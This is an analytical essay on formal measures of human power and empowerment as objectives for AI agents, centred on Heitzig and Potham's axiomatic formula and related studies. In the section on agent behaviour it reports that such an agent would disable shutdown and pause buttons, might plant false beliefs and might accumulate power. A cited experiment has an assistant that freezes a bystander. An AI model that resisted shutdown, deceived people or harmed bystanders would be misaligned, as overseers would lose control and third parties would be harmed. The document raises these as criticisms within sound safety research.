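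Another reply is to compare the world itself, rather than the agent's abilities, with the baseline. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to track billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. A payment would then count as a change no matter who made it. But someone still has to choose the facts and their weights. For example, if impact depended on how much mass an action eventually moved, a tiny change in the Earth's orbit could count for more than the death of everyone on Earth.

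## Axioms for measuring and protecting human power

An agent that locks employees out of the company's files reduces their options, even if it keeps all of its own options. How much they lose depends on how the agent responds to them. They lose very little if it restores access whenever somebody asks, but everything they could do with the files if it never does.

### Game forms

Suppose an employee can ask the agent for a PDF or a Word file, and the agent either complies or files a PDF whatever she asks for:

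| | Agent complies | Agent always files a PDF |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for a PDF | PDF | PDF |
| She asks for a Word file | Word file | PDF |

This table is a game form, which lists the players, their strategies and the outcome of every combination of strategies, but not the players' preferences. The employee has two strategies, but her menu of outcomes depends on what the agent does.

Other people's options can help or harm us without changing our own. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, imagines a man who walks in a forest every weekend until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. He can still walk there, but he now risks being shot. In another example, a country lets its doctors practise modern medicine for the first time, and their patients benefit.

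Bervoets derives two rankings of game forms that use the person's preferences. The Max ranking compares the best outcomes that could occur, and the MaxMin ranking compares the best outcomes that the person can guarantee. If the employee prefers Word files, Max ranks her situation equally with one where she always gets a Word file, while MaxMin ranks it equally with one where she can only get a PDF.

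Both derivations include an axiom close to Kreps's axiom for indirect utility, so only the person's best strategy counts. They differ mainly in how they treat an increase in other people's options. Under the axioms for Max, it never makes a person less free, which is wrong for the hunters, while under those for MaxMin it never makes a person freer, which is wrong for the doctors. Bervoets acknowledges that both assumptions are too extreme.

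Game forms can also be ranked without preferences. Bervoets (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, counts how many outcomes each strategy leaves open, and ranks people higher if their most predictable strategy leaves fewer. The employee scores 1, the best possible score, because asking for a PDF always produces one. But someone who can only get a PDF also scores 1. Bervoets treats predictability as one part of freedom. *A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* considers both the outcomes a person can bring about and those she can exclude. By asking for a PDF, the employee can bring one about and exclude a Word file.

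Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, adds information about how people actually behave. He starts with axioms on how a policy maker should rank institutions and derives a score with two parts for each player. The first is the expected value of the outcomes, as judged by the policy maker. The second measures freedom as the mutual information between the player's strategies and outcomes. If the employee asks for each format half the time, she has 1 bit of freedom when the agent always complies and 0.31 bits when it complies half the time.

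His main example is the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. By law, black passengers didn't have to give up their seats, but those who refused were arrested, and very few dared to refuse. A list of legal actions would leave out the arrests, while a list of possible actions would count refusing as an ordinary option. Mutual information is low here because almost everyone gave up their seat.

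However, it would also be low if almost everyone had been happy to stand. Effective empowerment has the same weakness, since it doesn't count options that nobody uses. Rommeswinkel treats roles rather than individuals as the players, which helps if people in the same role want different things, but the measure still can't distinguish a threat from a shared preference.

### When one person's gain is another's loss

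In Tarsney's pizza example, each friend has absolute power over the order because the others would go along with any suggestion, so power is not always rivalrous. But Tarsney thinks it must be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer, since one person can get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

Suppose two friends share one pizza with one of four toppings, and each is equally likely to want any of them, whatever the other wants. They want the same topping with probability 1/4. At best, one friend gets her wish when they disagree and both do when they agree, so their chances of success add up to at most 1 + 1/4. If they toss a coin to decide who chooses, each has a chance of 5/8. If one of them always chooses, she has a chance of 1 and the other has 1/4. Both arrangements reach the maximum total, so neither friend's chance can rise unless the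 other's falls. If they order separate pizzas, both can have a chance of 1.

Tarsney reaches a different answer because he takes the friends' actual dispositions as given, while this calculation averages over what each friend might want. Whether power is rivalrous therefore depends on whether people share a single result, how likely their wishes are to conflict, and whether we hold other people's wishes fixed.

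Similar results hold for POWER. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) shows that a person's POWER is highest if teammates always work to maximise her reward and lowest if they always work to minimise it. A related post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports that in a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is always another's loss, the players' total POWER is the same in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone).

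### Measuring what a person can achieve

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes giving AI agents the objective of increasing human power. The agent needs a list of possible goals, a model of how each person would act if they had each goal, and a model of how the world responds, but it doesn't need to know what anyone wants.

A goal is a set of states. For example, the goal "the client has the report" is the set of all states in which the client has it, in any format. Every state must belong to at least one possible goal.

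A person's capability C for a goal is the discounted probability that she attains it. It is 1 if she has already attained the goal and 0 if she can't, and attaining it after n steps counts γⁿ as much as attaining it now. The calculation uses the agent's own policy and averages over what other people might want, as in the example with two friends. Heitzig and Potham give axioms that narrow down the formula for C but don't fully determine it, and they choose the simplest formula that satisfies the axioms.

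A person's power, in bits, is then

I = log₂ (the sum of Cᶻ over all possible goals),

where z is a number greater than 1. If she can be certain of attaining any one of k goals, and no others, the sum is k and her power is log₂ k. This ignores discounting, as do the examples below unless they mention it.

### How the axioms lead to the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms:

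- Neutrality: power depends on how many goals have each level of capability, and not on which goals they are.
- Monotonicity: greater capability for any goal means more power, and small changes in capability make only small differences.
- Independence: if a person's capability for some goal is the same in two situations, that goal doesn't affect which situation gives her more power.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal that she can't attain changes nothing.
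- Reliability: shifting some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delay: multiplying all capabilities by the same factor, between 0 and 1, doesn't change the order of situations.
- Composition: if two parts of the world don't affect each other, and each goal combines a goal for one part with a goal for the other, the powers add up.

The proof has four steps:

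1. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, neutrality, monotonicity and independence imply that we can rank situations by adding up f(C) over all goals, for some increasing function f. The axiom on unreachable goals makes f(0) = 0.
2. The delay axiom allows f to be a positive power of C, a logarithm or the negative of a negative power. Only a positive power has a finite value when C is 0, so f(C) is proportional to Cᶻ.
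3. The reliability axiom requires f to rise more and more steeply, so z is greater than 1.
4. For the composition axiom, suppose a person can choose any of three report formats and, separately, any of four meeting times. She then has 3 × 4 = 12 combined goals. The sums multiply but the powers have to add, so we need a logarithm: log₂ 12 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 4.

The last step assumes that the capability for a combined goal is the product of the two separate capabilities. With discounting, this is only approximately true. If a person can attain both goals together in one step, the combined goal should be discounted by γ, but multiplying the two capabilities discounts it by γ².

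These axioms resemble the ones Pattanaik and Xu used to derive the counting rule. Neutrality is a strong form of anonymity. When every capability is either 0 or 1, neutrality means that only the number of attainable goals matters, and monotonicity means that more is better. Together, these two axioms give the counting rule without independence, which Pattanaik and Xu needed because their anonymity axiom covered only single-option menus.

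The formula therefore also ranks menu P above menu Q if each result is a separate goal.

### The preference for reliability

Suppose Jill can choose to become an engineer or a teacher and be sure of succeeding, or can instead try for any one of four occupations with a 1/2 chance of success. With z = 1, the sum would be 2 in both cases. With z = 2, the two sure options still give a sum of 2 (1 bit), but the four risky ones give 4 × (1/2)² = 1 (0 bits).

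With z = 1, the sum is the number of goals multiplied by the probability that a person with a randomly chosen goal attains it. Situations would then rank by expected indirect utility, with a utility of 1 for attaining the goal and 0 otherwise. The reliability axiom rules out this ranking. If Jill's chance of becoming an engineer rises from 90% to 100% while her chance of becoming a teacher falls from 50% to 40%, her average chance is unchanged, but under the axiom her power rises. This result is questionable because a person who wants to teach is worse off, and an agent that follows the formula has a reason to make easy goals easier at the expense of difficult ones.

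Heitzig and Potham recommend z = 2, partly for symmetry. If a person can choose any of eight outcomes, she has 3 bits. If the outcome is random and she has no influence over it, the sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, so she has −3 bits. They interpret this as chance having all the power. But if the outcome is fixed in advance, she has 0 bits. An agent would therefore prefer to fix the outcome, although the person can't affect it in either case.

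Empowerment is 0 in both of these cases. More generally, Heitzig and Potham prove that if a person makes a single choice, chooses perfectly and has each end result as a separate goal, her power with z = 1 is at least as high as her empowerment. If she has menu Q and gets the wrong result 10% of the time, her empowerment is 0.53 bits. Her power is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits with z = 1 and log₂ 1.62 = 0.70 bits with z = 2.

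For higher values of z, the theorem compares power with a reduced version of empowerment, which subtracts z − 1 times the uncertainty left about the result once we know the person's action. In the example with z = 2, this gives 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 bits. The inequality can fail if people choose imperfectly, because mistakes reduce their power under the formula but not their empowerment.

### When more options mean less power

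To show what mistakes do, Heitzig and Potham suppose that an agent decides how many options, k, to offer a person. Each option attains a different goal. The person picks the right one with probability

eᵇ / (eᵇ + k − 1),

where b measures how accurately she chooses. If b is 0, she picks at random, and as b rises she makes fewer mistakes. Her power is the logarithm of k times this probability raised to the power z. Another option adds a goal but makes a mistake more likely, and the two effects balance when

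k = (eᵇ − 1) / (z − 1).

With b = 2 and z = 2, this is 6.4, so the best whole number is 6:

| Options offered | Chance of picking the right one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits |

Monotonicity for menus therefore fails by design. With more than 40 options, this person has less power than if she had no choice. The monotonicity axiom in the derivation still holds, because it concerns a person's capability for each goal, and adding options lowers her capability for the goals she could already attain.

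People also make many mistakes with the best menu. At the best size, the chance of picking the right option is always slightly more than (z − 1)/z, which is 1/2 when z = 2. A more accurate person doesn't make fewer mistakes, because the agent offers her more options. For accurate people to succeed about nine times in ten, z would have to be about 10. The formula also assumes that people can't ignore most of a long menu, though they often do.

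### Adding up power across people and time

To combine the powers of different people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ (the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people),

where ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the measure penalises inequality. If ξ = 1 and everyone's options are certain, each person contributes one divided by the number of their options. A person with one option contributes 1 and a person with 1,000 contributes 0.001, so the people with the fewest options largely determine the total.

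The axioms again include anonymity, monotonicity and independence, now applied to people instead of goals. Two more axioms make the measure focus on people with little power. Under one, adding an all-powerful person doesn't change the total. Under the other, transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as long as the first person doesn't end up with less power than the second.

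With ξ = 1 and z = 2, the total for the friends who share a pizza is −0.36 bits if they toss a coin and −2.09 if one of them always chooses. With separate pizzas, it is 1 bit. The measure also detects the lockout, because the total falls by 3 bits if ten employees each go from eight sure options to one, even if the agent could restore their access with a command that it never gives.

A high ξ gives people with little power very strong protection. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to others who started with 1 bit can make up for it unless there are more than 2^ξ − 1 of them. That limit is one person if ξ = 1 and 1,023 people if ξ = 10. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights.

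Heitzig and Potham combine power over time in a similar way, giving less weight to later periods. The axioms for time and for uncertainty allow formulas that penalise variation, reward it or ignore it. They choose formulas that penalise it, but the axioms don't require this aversion to bad periods and to risk.

### How such an agent would behave

The agent is more likely to choose actions with higher long-term scores, but it doesn't always choose the highest, because its models may contain errors and the measure probably misses some important aspects of power. Heitzig and Potham work out the agent's behaviour in a few simple situations, but report no experiments.

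Suppose a person gives an agent the wrong command 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. If the agent obeys immediately, the person's capability for her goal is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again when her answers disagree, her capability rises to 0.96. Asking twice gives a slightly lower capability than asking once, because of the delay and the chance of a mistaken answer.

The agent also makes binding commitments about what it will do, because people can plan better if they know how it will respond. If power rises in proportion to resources, the agent divides the resources equally.

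The agent's response to being switched off is more worrying. In one example, a person has 90 bits of power without the agent and 100 with its help, and the agent can disable a pause button and a destroy button. It disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to press it, because losing the agent would permanently reduce her power. It also disables the pause button if it expects her to press it more than about one time in eleven. An agent that overestimated how much it helps people would therefore resist being switched off when they most needed to switch it off.

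Heitzig and Potham also expect that the agent might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped those people attain their goals. It might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, since its own power doesn't enter the score. They are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, because the agent would cause them only when doing so increased human power as the formula measures it. But these effects are a reason to doubt that the formula captures everything we want to protect.

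### The model of people and the list of goals

The agent's estimate of a person's power depends on its model of how she behaves. With z = 2, an agent that believes b = 3 will offer her about 19 options, but one that believes b = 1 will offer her only two. If the agent underestimates people, it will take choices away from them and count this as empowering them. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models.

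Neutrality gives equal weight to all goals, including trivial and harmful ones. If poisoning a colleague and making him lunch are both possible goals, the ability to do each adds the same amount to a person's power. Total power across people may still fall if the colleague is poisoned, because he loses power. But this doesn't protect people from harms that leave their options unchanged, such as an insult. Dividing a trivial goal into many versions also increases its weight, so the measure again depends on how finely goals are divided.

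The list of goals can determine which of two situations ranks higher. An example is Tarsney's choice between Exclude, which rules out one of three outcomes, and Boost, which makes one more likely. If each goal is to get one particular outcome, Exclude gives a capability of 1/2 for each goal and Boost gives 3/5, so Boost ranks higher. If each goal is to avoid one particular outcome, Exclude gives 1 and Boost gives 4/5, so Exclude ranks higher. Using the measure doesn't require knowing a person's actual goals, but it still requires a judgement about which goals to count.

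Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state as a separate goal. This avoids having to choose a list of goals, but the ranking then depends on how finely the model divides states. They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updating the weights as the agent learns about her. Unlikely goals would then have less influence, but the measure would no longer be neutral between goals.

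### Helping one person at another's expense

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler way of training AI systems to empower people. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was in programs written by people, then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose estimated probability stayed above a threshold.

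In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can leave important choices to its user without knowing the user's goal. But the method uses predictability to identify important choices, and a programmer may still want to decide on a line of code that is predictable. The method also considers only one person.

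Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. On five-by-five grids, an assistant moved boxes to help a user, while the bystander pursued goals of their own. One version of the assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

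| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues' definition counts any reduction, however small. An assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would score about 50%, so most of these figures are weak evidence of a general tendency to harm bystanders. The 96% figure is much stronger evidence. The assistant with that score repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby, probably because the bystander got in the user's way.

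In other layouts, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal or left the bystander trapped in a corner. Yang and colleagues also prove that a bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough to outweigh any gains to the bystander from the assistant's other actions.

One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this on 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

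The sum gave both people equal weight and didn't penalise inequality, so a large gain for the user could still outweigh a loss for the bystander. Heitzig and Potham's formula would limit such trade-offs, but the agent would need to model every bystander's behaviour. Yang and colleagues point out that even their simpler sum may require an assistant to know more about each bystander's possible actions than is realistic.
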